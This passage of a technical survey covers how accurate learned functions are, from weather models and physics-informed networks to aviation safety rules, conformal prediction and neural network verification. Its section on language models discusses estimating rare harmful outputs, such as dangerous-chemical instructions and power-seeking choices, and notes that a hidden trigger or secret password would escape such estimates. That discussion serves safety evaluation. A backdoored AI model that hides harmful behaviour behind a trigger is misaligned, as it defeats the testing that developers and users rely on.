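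Many AI weather models also work in repeated steps, predicting the atmosphere several hours ahead and using each prediction as the next input. Their overall scores average over the whole globe and many days, so a severe storm has little effect on them. Suppose a model's wind forecasts typically have an error of 2 metres per second, but are off by 30 metres per second within 200 kilometres of the centre of one storm. That area is about 0.025% of the Earth's surface, so the global root mean square error that day rises from 2.00 to 2.05. If the storm lasts three days, the error over the year rises to 2.0005.

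A separate score for strong storms would reveal the failure. Storms stronger than any in the training data are a harder problem, because the samples alone cannot determine the right forecast, just as they could not determine a function's values inside a gap in the data. Conventional weather models have an advantage here, since the laws of motion they use also apply to record storms. Researchers can measure how well a learned model forecasts such storms by removing all storms above a certain strength from its training data and testing it on them.

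### Searching for a minimum

When an engineer uses a learned function to find the shape with the least drag, the search tends to select inputs where the prediction is too low. Suppose the true function is u(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, and the learned function h equals u except for a triangular dip at x = 0.8, with depth 1 and half-width 0.0001. The average absolute error is 0.00005, and a test on 1,000 random points has about a 90% chance of missing the dip. But the minimum of h is at x = 0.8, where h predicts −0.36 and the true value is 0.64. The true minimum is 0, at x = 0.

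Uniform accuracy ε rules this out. If a minimises h and b minimises u, then

u(a) ≤ h(a) + ε ≤ h(b) + ε ≤ u(b) + 2ε,

so the chosen input is within 2ε of the best possible value. The first step requires that h is not much too low at a, and the last that h is not much too high at b. Predictions that are far too high at other inputs do no harm, so a search needs less than full uniform accuracy.

Choosing the candidate with the best prediction can select a large error even when the model's error has no spike. Suppose a chemist uses a model to screen a million molecules that are in fact equally good, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The prediction for the molecule that looks best will be too favourable by about 0.49 on average, nearly five times the standard deviation.

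A search that follows the slope of h downhill would probably miss the narrow dip in the example. But with many variables, a dip can be wide and still fill a tiny fraction of the space, like the cube in 20 dimensions, so the search is more likely to reach it.

The engineer can check the result with one run of the simulation at x = 0.8, which gives 0.64 and exposes the mistake. The engineer can then add this value to the training data, retrain the model and search again. Each round can remove a false minimum, although there may be very many in high dimensions. The check does not reveal a good design that the model wrongly predicts to be poor.

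### The accuracy that training achieves

Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *the gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, ran the first systematic test of whether trained networks reach the accuracy expected in scientific computing. They trained ReLU networks of many widths and depths, mostly on up to about 1,000 exact samples, and repeated each setting with 20 sets of samples. For comparison, they fitted polynomials by compressed sensing. This method starts from about 3,000 possible terms, more than there are samples, so many polynomials fit the data. It selects the one with the smallest weighted sum of absolute coefficients, which favours polynomials with few terms and low degree.

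On very smooth functions, the networks rarely got beyond four correct digits, whereas the polynomials reliably reached six or seven. For

exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈) / 64),

the networks reached no more than three digits and the polynomials nearly eight. These digits refer to the L^2 error relative to the size of the function, which Adcock and Dexter chose so that they could use one measure for smooth and discontinuous functions. The largest errors may have been much worse.

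Networks did better on less regular targets. For another function of eight variables, the polynomials had a relative error of about 0.02, and the best networks' error was about five times smaller. For a function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a slanted plane, the polynomials failed to converge in two and four dimensions. The networks improved on them but reached at most two digits of accuracy.

The stopping rule explains part of the four-digit limit. In most runs, training could stop once the mean squared error on the samples fell to 5 × 10^(−7), a typical error of 0.0007. Adcock and Dexter also ran some tests with more precise arithmetic and a threshold of 5 × 10^(−16), a typical error of 2 × 10^(−8), but they still could not usually get beyond four digits. They studied one kind of network and expected some variations to do better.

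Some networks also fitted the samples closely but had large errors between sample points. One with 20 hidden layers of 200 units met the first threshold on noiseless data but had a sharp spike near x = 0.2334. A network with 800 units per layer had several spikes. The experiment by Berner and colleagues, where the largest error was 68 times the average, used a target from the same family of test functions.

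Adcock and Dexter then proved what they call a practical existence theorem. Unlike the approximation theorems behind the theory-to-practice gap, it also provides a training procedure. The hidden layers have fixed weights and compute close approximations to a set of polynomials, and training adjusts only the output weights. It minimises the error on the samples plus a weighted sum of the absolute output weights, much as compressed sensing does. For an analytic target, a function so smooth that it has a convergent power series around every point, the largest error is then, with high probability, at most

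C · exp(−γ·s^(1/d)),

where s grows like the square root of the number of samples, up to logarithmic factors, and C and γ do not depend on the number of samples. This is a bound in the uniform norm. It shrinks quickly in one dimension, where four times as many samples double the number of correct digits. With eight variables, doubling the digits takes 4^8, or about 65,000, times as many samples.

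The theorem shows that the four-digit limit is not inherent to neural networks. But its network is a polynomial method in a different form, and Adcock and Dexter expect it to be no more accurate than compressed sensing. The network also loses the flexibility that made ordinary networks better on discontinuous targets. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) reported that an analysis of ordinary training was still lacking, particularly of how many samples it needs.

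Later training methods have removed the limit for some problems. In *Multi-stage Neural Networks*, Wang and Lai (2023) train one network on the target and a second on the remaining error. This error is hard to learn because it is small and oscillates quickly, so they scale it up to a typical size of 1 and rescale the inputs. They then scale the second network's output back down and add it to the first's. With further stages, they reduce errors from about 10^(−5) to nearly 10^(−16), the limit of standard double-precision arithmetic. *Spectrum-Informed Multistage Neural Networks* (2024) describes this precision as a result for one-dimensional regression. The method makes training more accurate but adds no information about the target, so the lower bounds on the number of samples still apply.

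### Physics-informed networks

A scientist who knows the differential equation that a function satisfies can train a network without any values of the solution. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, represents the solution as a network h. A computer can calculate the exact derivatives of h at any input and insert them into the equation. The residual is the amount by which the equation fails to hold. Training usually minimises the mean squared residual at random points, plus a similar term for the boundary conditions. If the equation contains second derivatives, the network needs smooth activations, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist.

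This differs from learning from samples, because the residual can be computed at any input. But the user cares about the error of the solution, and how well a small residual limits that error depends on the equation. For the equation u′(x) = φ(x) between 0 and 1, with a known value at 0 that the network matches, the slope of the error is the residual. The error at every x is therefore at most the average absolute residual, so a small average guarantees uniform accuracy.

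In higher dimensions, a network can have a small L^2 residual and still have a large error at some points. The Poisson equation specifies the sum of a function's second derivatives, and describes, for example, a steady temperature. Suppose the network's error is a smooth bump with height 1 and radius r in n dimensions. Its second derivatives are of order 1/r², and its volume is of order r^n, so the L^2 norm of the residual is of order r^(n/2 − 2). For n above 4, this norm shrinks to zero as the bump gets narrower, even though the largest error remains 1. With ten variables and r = 0.1, it is about 0.001, ignoring constants. The average error is still small, because if the region is bounded and the network is correct at the boundary, a small L^2 residual guarantees a small L^2 error for this equation.

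For some equations, a small L^2 residual does not guarantee even that. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L^2 Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, study Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which arise in optimal control. The solution u(x, t) is the lowest expected cost a controller can achieve from state x at time t. They prove that for one such equation with n state variables and any p up to n/4, some smooth functions have an arbitrarily small L^p residual and the correct final values, but are arbitrarily far from the solution. For p = 2, this happens with eight or more variables. With 100 variables, even a small L^25 residual does not guarantee a small error. For quadratic control costs, p slightly above 50 is enough, provided the error in the final values is small in a much higher norm.

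The theorem measures errors over an unbounded space, and shows that such bad approximations exist, not that training finds them. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore tested what happens in practice. They replaced the mean squared residual with the largest residual plus a multiple of the largest boundary error. To approximate these maxima, which can't be computed exactly during training, the method draws random points, moves each one 20 times in a direction that increases the residual, and adjusts the network to reduce the residual at the new points. Adversarial training uses the same idea against altered inputs.

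They tried this on a control problem with a known solution, using networks with 4,096 units in each hidden layer. The table gives the average absolute error of the solution relative to its average size.

| Training | 100 variables | 250 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared residual | 3.47% | 6.74% |
| Best of three refinements that still use mean squared residuals | 3.05% | 6.72% |
| Approximate largest residual | 0.27% | 0.95% |

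With 100 variables, the new method reduced the error from 11.3% to 2.2% on a measure that includes the solution's derivatives, which determine the best control. All methods trained for the same number of iterations, but each iteration of the new method takes much more computation because it moves the points, so the comparison somewhat favours the new method.

The method also needs careful tuning. With 100 variables, moving the points in steps of 0.2 instead of 0.05 raised the error from 0.27% to 8.8%, which is worse than ordinary training. Minimising a high L^p norm directly did not work as well, giving errors of 2.4% for p = 4, 54% for p = 8 and 113% for p = 16. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to such losses being difficult to minimise.

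The errors in the table are averages, and the paper does not report the solution's largest error over all states. For these equations, even a low average error in the solution can require a residual that is small everywhere. This is the reason to control the largest residual, even if not every state needs an accurate prediction.

### Learned approximations in proofs

Mathematicians have used PINNs to look for solutions that blow up in fluid equations such as the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. A solution blows up if it starts smooth but its velocity gradients become infinite after a finite time. In a self-similar blow-up, the flow keeps the same shape while it shrinks and intensifies. Rescaling space and time turns the flow into a fixed profile that satisfies its own equation, and mathematicians can train a network to find this profile and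 the scaling rate together.

A good approximate profile does not prove that an exact one exists. A standard way to get from the approximate profile to a proof resembles showing that x² = 2 has a solution near 1.414. At x = 1.414, the residual x² − 2 is about −0.0006 and the slope of x² is about 2.8, so raising x by about 0.0002 should remove the residual. Since the slope changes little over this distance, an exact solution must lie nearby.

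For a profile, three quantities matter: the size of the residual, a bound β on how much a small residual can change the solution, and a bound K on how quickly the equation's linear approximation changes. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem guarantees an exact solution nearby if the residual is at most

1 / (2β²K).

If β is 1,000 and K is 1, the residual must be at most 5 × 10^(−7). The proof needs rigorous bounds on all three quantities over the whole domain. Testing many points is not enough, because the residual could spike between them and invalidate the proof.

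*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for unstable blow-ups. These occur only for exactly the right starting conditions, so a simulation that steps forward in time tends to drift away from them. The team built known symmetries and the behaviour at infinity into the networks, used a high-precision optimiser, and trained in several stages. They judged each profile by its largest residual on a dense grid. Earlier PINNs had reduced the residual only to about 10^(−3) for the Boussinesq equations, which closely resemble the Euler equations with a boundary.

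| Equations | Profiles found | Largest residual on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional model (CCF) | stable and first unstable | about 10^(−13) |
| One-dimensional model (CCF) | second unstable | about 10^(−7) |
| Flow through porous material | stable and three unstable | 10^(−11) to 10^(−8) |
| Boussinesq | stable and three unstable | 10^(−8) to 10^(−7) |

According to Wang, Bennani and colleagues, computer-assisted proofs currently require a precision of about 10^(−13), which only two of these profiles reach. The others are strong candidates. As a further check, the team analysed how small disturbances grow and found exactly n unstable directions for the nth unstable profile.

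Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou proved blow-up for the Euler equations with a boundary, starting from a numerical profile. *Analytic finite-rank corrections for singularly weighted estimates in a computer-assisted proof* (2026) identifies the main difficulty in such proofs as controlling the errors around the approximate profile. Chen and Hou measure these errors partly by weighted averages, with weights that become infinite at certain points, so an approximation can be uniformly accurate and still fail to meet the proof's requirements. *Singularity Formation* (2026) describes a similar approach to the question of whether certain weak solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, are unique. That proof also starts from a numerical profile and then shows that an exact solution exists nearby.

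In September 2026, *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* presented a learned profile for a fluid that fills all of space, without a boundary. The researchers converted the network into piecewise polynomials, whose values and derivatives are easier to bound rigorously. *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026) reduces the remaining argument to a large but finite list of estimates. The researchers still have to verify these estimates with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges that are certain to contain the exact values.

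Also in September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. This is the most famous recent result on blow-up, and it did not come from a learned profile. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof and that the Lean proof checker has verified it. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) contrasts this approach, in which language models construct the proof, with verifying networks that approximate a solution.

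In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu proved blow-up for the Euler equations without a boundary or outside forces (*Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, 2026). They add waves of ever higher frequency, each strengthening the next. Their proof also uses approximate solutions, but they construct these by hand and prove that the residuals tend to zero.

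*Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision* (2026) starts from a water wave found by a neural network, bounds its error with interval arithmetic, and verifies the resulting certificate in a proof assistant. The researchers believe they are the first to complete all three steps. A large language model helped write the certification and its formal version, but the proof assistant checks the certificate, so the result does not depend on trusting either the language model or the network.

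## Rare failures: guarantees between the average and the worst case

Safety engineers usually accept that a system has some chance of failing. They define risk as a combination of a harm's severity and probability, and regulators limit how often each kind of failure may occur. An aircraft system failure that would only slightly increase the crew's workload may occur at most once per thousand flight hours, while one that could destroy an airliner may occur at most once per billion.

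Such a limit applies to an average, because a component's failure probability is its expected zero-one loss. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed that developers calculate an upper bound on a classifier's expected loss and use it to calculate how often the whole system could cause a hazard. They note that this is more ambitious than the treatment of ordinary car software, for which the safety standard relies on strict development procedures and requires no failure probability.

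Under a rule of this kind, a component may have the one-in-a-million spike from the earlier examples if the harm is small enough and the component is used few enough times. A service that answers a billion requests a day would hit the spike about a thousand times daily.

### How many tests a low failure rate takes

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when

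p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the failure rate were above about 3/n, the probability of passing n tests in a row would be below 5%. So n tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the bound of 0.15% for the transformer that solved all 2,048 logic puzzles.

The rule does not depend on the number of input variables, so testing avoids the exponential growth in samples that uniform accuracy requires. But a limit of one in a billion still takes three billion tests without a failure. If each test is an hour of flight, one aircraft would need about 340,000 years. If one failure occurs during the tests, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the same limit requires about 4.7 billion hours.

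Engineers can avoid such programmes by combining several parts. If three obstacle detectors each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle one time in a billion. About 3,000 tests without a miss are enough to establish the rate for each detector.

However, these tests do not show that the detectors fail independently. Suppose 1% of each detector's misses happen in thick fog, when the other two also miss. All three then miss together at least once in 100,000 times, which is 10,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Neural networks that learned from the same images are especially likely to share mistakes. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tells developers who duplicate a function to check that the copies' errors are uncorrelated. Checking directly that the joint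 failure rate is one in a billion would again take three billion tests.

### Guarantees for small groups of inputs

A system with a low overall failure rate can still fail often in one rare situation. One way to limit this is to require a small average loss for every group of inputs above a certain size.

Let P be the distribution of the test inputs and Q the distribution in use, and let w(x) be the density of Q at x divided by the density of P. Suppose that w(x) is at most B everywhere, so no input is more than B times as common in use as in testing. For a loss ℓ(x) that is never negative,

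expected loss under Q = mean under P of w(x)·ℓ(x) ≤ B × expected loss under P.

The bound for the drug-response model that moves to a second hospital is an example. It is usually pessimistic, because its two sides are equal only if all the loss falls on inputs with total probability at most 1/B under P.

The exact worst case is easy to find. The weight w must average 1 under P and cannot exceed B. To make the mean of w·ℓ as large as possible, we set w to B on the fraction 1/B of inputs with the largest loss, and to 0 on all others. Moving weight to any other input would replace a larger loss with a smaller one. With α = 1/B, this gives

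largest expected loss over all Q with w ≤ 1/α = average loss over the worst fraction α of inputs under P.

The right-hand side is the conditional value at risk, a measure that banks use for extreme losses. At α = 1 it is the ordinary expected loss. As α goes to 0 it approaches the largest loss, the case where the distribution can change arbitrarily.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle. Its error is 0.1 metres on 99% of inputs, 1 metre on 0.99% and 20 metres on 0.01%. The last two groups make up the worst 1% of inputs, and their average error is (0.0099 × 1 + 0.0001 × 20)/0.01 = 1.19 metres.

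| Worst fraction α | B = 1/α | Average error over the worst fraction (m) | Simple bound, B × expected error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.19 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.9 | 111 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 20 | 1,109 |

If no situation becomes more than a hundred times as common as it was in testing, the average error stays below 1.2 metres, although the largest error is 20 metres.

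These figures take more tests to estimate than the plain average, because only a fraction α of the tests fall among the worst inputs. Out of 10,000 tests, about 100 fall among the worst 1% of inputs, but on average only one falls among the worst 0.01%. With probability 37%, the test set contains no 20-metre error. The number of tests needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, whatever the number of variables. A guarantee for every group that makes up at least one in a thousand inputs is therefore feasible in many cases where uniform accuracy is not. But neither bound covers a situation that never occurs under P.

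### Prediction intervals

Developers can also use conformal prediction to estimate how far off a prediction from any model h may be. They set aside n labelled examples not used in training, calculate the error |y − h(x)| on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, let t be the error in position 0.9·(n + 1), rounded up. With 999 examples, this is the 900th smallest error. For a new input x, the method returns the interval from h(x) − t to h(x) + t.

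If the new example comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks among all the errors, so it is at most t with probability at least 90%. The argument works for any distribution and any model, though a bad model produces wide intervals.

The 90% is an average over inputs. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's patients are children. If the intervals contain the true value for 97% of the adults, they may contain it for only 27% of the children and still reach 90% overall.

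Coverage of 90% at each separate input would prevent this, but it is impossible without further assumptions when inputs vary continuously. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) discusses this result. The reasoning is similar to the bump argument for ReLU networks. If we change the labels to some value v within a ball around any input x, and the ball is so small that the samples will almost certainly miss it, the method receives the same data as before and returns the same interval at x. That interval must now contain v with probability 90%. Since v could be any number, the interval must have infinite length on average.

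Foygel Barber and colleagues therefore consider a weaker requirement, 90% coverage within every group of inputs that has probability at least δ. A crude method achieves this by lowering the overall miss rate to 0.1·δ. No input is more than 1/δ times as common within such a group as in the whole population, so the density bound limits the group's miss rate to 0.1. If δ is 1%, the overall coverage has to be 99.9%. With normally distributed errors, this doubles the length of the intervals, from 1.64 to 3.29 standard deviations on each side. Foygel Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can do better than this one without assumptions about the distribution.

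The user can get a stronger guarantee by naming the important groups in advance. For example, the hospital can calibrate separately on children to guarantee 90% coverage for them. But a finite interval with miss rate α requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples from the group, which is nine for 90% coverage and 999,999 for a miss rate of one in a million. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups and to every weighting w that the user can build from a chosen finite list of functions. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) instead makes the intervals wider at inputs with more variable labels. This often makes coverage more even in practice, but the method still guarantees only average coverage.

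### From a safety objective to an error rate per image

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to turn an aviation limit on failures into a requirement for a neural network. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The network looks for the sign in each camera image. The pilot is still expected to see the sign, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10^(−3) per flight hour. The safety analysis divides this limit among the parts of the system and allows the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10^(−4) of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

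The network gets 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if at least six of them show one. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If each image has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, the failure probability is

P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12−i), summed over i = 7, …, 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This equals 2 × 10^(−4) at p ≈ 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, which gives a failure probability of 5 × 10^(−5). A network that overlooks the sign in every tenth image can thus be part of a system that overlooks one sign in 20,000.

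To verify the network, Pai bounds the difference between its miss rate in testing and its true expected loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, this difference is below 0.012 with probability 99.9% if the network is tested on 26,393 independent images. That bound is about half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124.

This calculation assumes that the network's misses are independent, but misses on successive images of one sign are not. If the network gave the same answer on all 12 images, the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. In a less extreme case, low sun raises the network's miss rate per image to 80% on 1% of approaches, and the rate on the others is 9.3%. The average is still 10%, so the network meets its requirement. But the system fails on 98% of the approaches with low sun, and its overall failure rate is nearly 1%, about 50 times the limit.

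Pai acknowledges the dependence and replies that the formula only sets the requirements, while verification has to use realistic sequences of images. This is reasonable, but in the low-sun example a network can meet the per-image requirement while the system far exceeds its limit. The evidence that the system meets its limit therefore has to come from tests of the complete detector. By the rule of three, 15,000 approaches without a missed sign show a failure rate below 2 × 10^(−4) with 95% confidence, however strongly the images within each approach depend on one another. Reaching 99.9% confidence takes about 34,500 approaches. The approaches themselves must still be independent and typical of real operation, so 15,000 runs at one airport in one week of good weather would not be sufficient. Pai also considers his requirements too optimistic because they leave out false alarms.

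### Representative data and EASA's rules

EASA developed its approach partly in two studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. The first examined a system that guides landings by camera, and the second a system that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting approach, which extends the usual cycle of specifying, building and testing a system with separate stages for managing the data, training the model and verifying what it has learned. According to the report, any performance guarantee requires the inputs in operation to fit the distribution identified during development.

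The 2024 guidance by EASA asks developers for a numerical bound on the generalisation gap. One formula it offers limits the gap to

√[(V·ln(2n/V) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

for n training samples and VC dimension V. For a network with a VC dimension of one million, a gap of at most 0.01 takes about 124 billion samples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks, and suggests a separate test set as an alternative. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent test samples estimate the failure rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

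EASA also warns that these errors are averages. It tells developers to examine the cases with the largest errors, identify the operating conditions where they cluster, and restrict the system's use or add safeguards. This is an informal way of examining the worst fraction of inputs. Because experience is limited, EASA will not initially accept learned components at the two highest levels of criticality. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented a draft industry standard that has a similar limit and covers only models that stop learning before they enter service.

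A representative data set has to include all relevant conditions, and to estimate a failure rate it also needs them in the right proportions. Suppose a detector fails in 0.1% of cases in clear air and 5% in fog, and 1% of flights are in fog. The true failure rate is about 0.15%, but a test set that is half fog would give 2.6%, and one without fog would give 0.1%. The half-fog set is more useful because the developer can weight its results by the real frequency of fog, while tests in clear air can't be used to estimate the failure rate in fog.

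Knowing which conditions matter is harder than weighting them. In slides from a research project on approving machine learning, EASA (2024) and its contractors conclude that developers often do not address whether their data are complete and representative, and that few tools exist for this. How often each condition occurs can also change after approval. In its guidance, EASA therefore expects a monitor that detects inputs outside the conditions the developer designed the system for, and a safe way to continue when that happens. EASA acknowledges that this monitoring can be much more complicated for images than for a few sensor readings.

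These ideas are now moving from guidance into regulation. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026) reports that the public comment period ended in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released a new draft of its guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). There may then be no pilot to see the sign when the detector misses it, so the permitted failure rate would have to be lower.

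### Driverless cars and a closed freeway

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) describes both an excellent average and a conspicuous rare failure for Waymo's driverless cars. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. But in November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

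An injury rate per mile could hardly have revealed this fault. Closures make up a tiny share of all miles, and a car that enters one without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count. A better measure is the proportion of closures that the cars handle correctly. It is also much easier to test than a crash rate, because developers can stage or simulate closures. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied closures without a mistake would show an error rate below 0.1%.

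The incident also illustrates why a fleet's miles are not fully independent tests. Cars with the same software are likely to respond to the same closure in the same way, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately.

The average is still the right measure of whether replacing human drivers reduces injuries overall, and the figures are strong evidence that it does on city streets. Evidence about deaths accumulates more slowly. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's 270 million miles would fall just short of this even without a death.

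### Rare outputs of language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale, since a model may answer billions of requests after being tested on a few thousand. Two groups have tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs without waiting for them to occur.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often small transformers of one, two and four layers would rank a particular word fragment first as the continuation, on inputs drawn from a specified distribution. They used about 4 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually produce no such case.

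The best methods used importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the rare output more likely, draw samples from a distribution Q that makes such inputs more common, and divide each hit by the density ratio w(x) to correct the estimate. If Q makes the output 10,000 times as common, each hit counts for roughly a ten-thousandth. Another approach, which extrapolates from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, did less well but still beat plain sampling. Importance sampling works only if the search finds the dangerous inputs. If a model misbehaves only after a secret password that the search misses, the estimate will be far too low.

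Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They use the fact that a model's answers are partly random, so each query has its own probability p of producing a harmful answer. When the harmful answer is a specific text, they can calculate even a tiny p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. They convert p into a score,

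s = −ln(−ln p),

and find that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above s falls roughly along a straight line. Extending the line predicts the highest score in a larger set of queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has a score above −3, and one in 1,000 has a score above −2. The line then predicts that one in 10,000 has a score above −1. Scores of −3, −2 and −1 correspond to probabilities of the harmful answer of 2 × 10^(−9), 0.06% and 6.6%, respectively. A test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably find no harmful answers, but a set of 10,000 queries is likely to include one that produces the harmful answer more than 6.6% of the time.

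Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they used to make them. The behaviours included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that gain power. In the tests on dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Forecasts this accurate can warn a developer that a behaviour absent from testing will probably appear in use, but they are too rough to show compliance with a strict numerical limit.

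The forecasts also assume that the deployed model receives the same kinds of queries as in the test, which is false if users search for harmful answers. They assume too that the line stays straight, which is false if the model has a hidden trigger, because ordinary queries don't reveal it and the high probability appears suddenly when someone types it.

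## Checking a trained model on every input

Someone who can read a network's weights may be able to rule out a narrow region of wrong outputs, which a buyer who can only query the network cannot do. The lower bound by Berner and colleagues applies to a learner that sees only sampled values of an unknown target, and so cannot tell whether the target has a pyramid between the samples. A checker has the trained network's weights, which determine its output at every input, and a written specification of which outputs are acceptable. Whether the network meets the specification everywhere is then a mathematical question, and answering it takes computing time instead of samples. For the exchange that trades on a learned approximation h of a pricing formula u, the specification is that |h(x) − u(x)| is at most the trading fee for every permitted trade x.

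### Grids

The simplest check is to divide the input space into cells and evaluate the network at their centres, as in the upper bound for learning ReLU networks. Suppose the inputs fill the unit cube in d dimensions and the error function has Lipschitz constant K, with distance again measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. If the cells have sides of length ε/K, the error anywhere in a cell exceeds the error at its centre by at most ε/2. So if the error is at most ε/2 at every centre, it is at most ε everywhere.

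The grid method takes about (K/ε)^d evaluations. For K = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 evaluations with two variables and 10^10 with five. With ten variables it is 10^20, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion evaluations per second. Because the method uses no information about the network except K, the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of variables, as does the number of samples needed to learn a function with small uniform error. The method also needs a proven value of K, and the provable bounds for trained networks are often enormous.

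### Intervals and branches

Better methods follow the calculation through the network's layers. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units:

h(x) = max(0, x + 0.5) − max(0, x − 0.5).

Suppose a trained model controls a valve, where 0 means closed and 1 means fully open, and we want to prove that its output always lies between 0 and 1.

Interval arithmetic gives a first bound. Since x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1.5. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, the second unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference therefore lies between −0.5 and 1.5, which is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The upper limit combines an output of 1.5 from the first unit, which occurs only at x = 1, with an output of 0 from the second, which occurs only when x is at most 0.5. In a deep network, such overestimates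 can build up from layer to layer.

We can get the exact range by considering separately whether each unit is on (its input is positive) or off:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to −0.5 | 0 |
| on | off | −0.5 to 0.5 | x + 0.5, so 0 to 1 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | (x + 0.5) − (x − 0.5) = 1 |
| off | on | none | – |

The output lies between 0 and 1 in every case, which proves that the network meets the specification. The same method works for any ReLU network. Once we fix which units are active, the output is a linear function of the input and the possible inputs satisfy linear inequalities, so linear programming can find the exact maximum. If the network violates the specification, the method finds an input for which it does.

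Checking is difficult because n units have 2^n combinations of states, about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Many combinations are impossible, like the last row of the table, and a good solver can dismiss large groups of them at once. But some networks are probably hard for every method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks that encode logical formulas. Each network can produce a certain output exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies its formula. A method that could check every ReLU network quickly would therefore also solve this satisfiability problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

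The leading tools combine bounds with branching. They bound each unit by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. In the valve example with x between 0.5 and 1, plain intervals would allow outputs from 0.5 to 1.5, while the x terms in the linear functions cancel and give exactly 1. If the bounds are too loose to show whether a violation exists, the tools split one unit into its two states, or split the range of an input, and bound each part again. They also search for a violation by moving inputs in the direction that makes the output worse.

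### Collision avoidance for aircraft

These methods began with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five numbers describing two aircraft and scores each of five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

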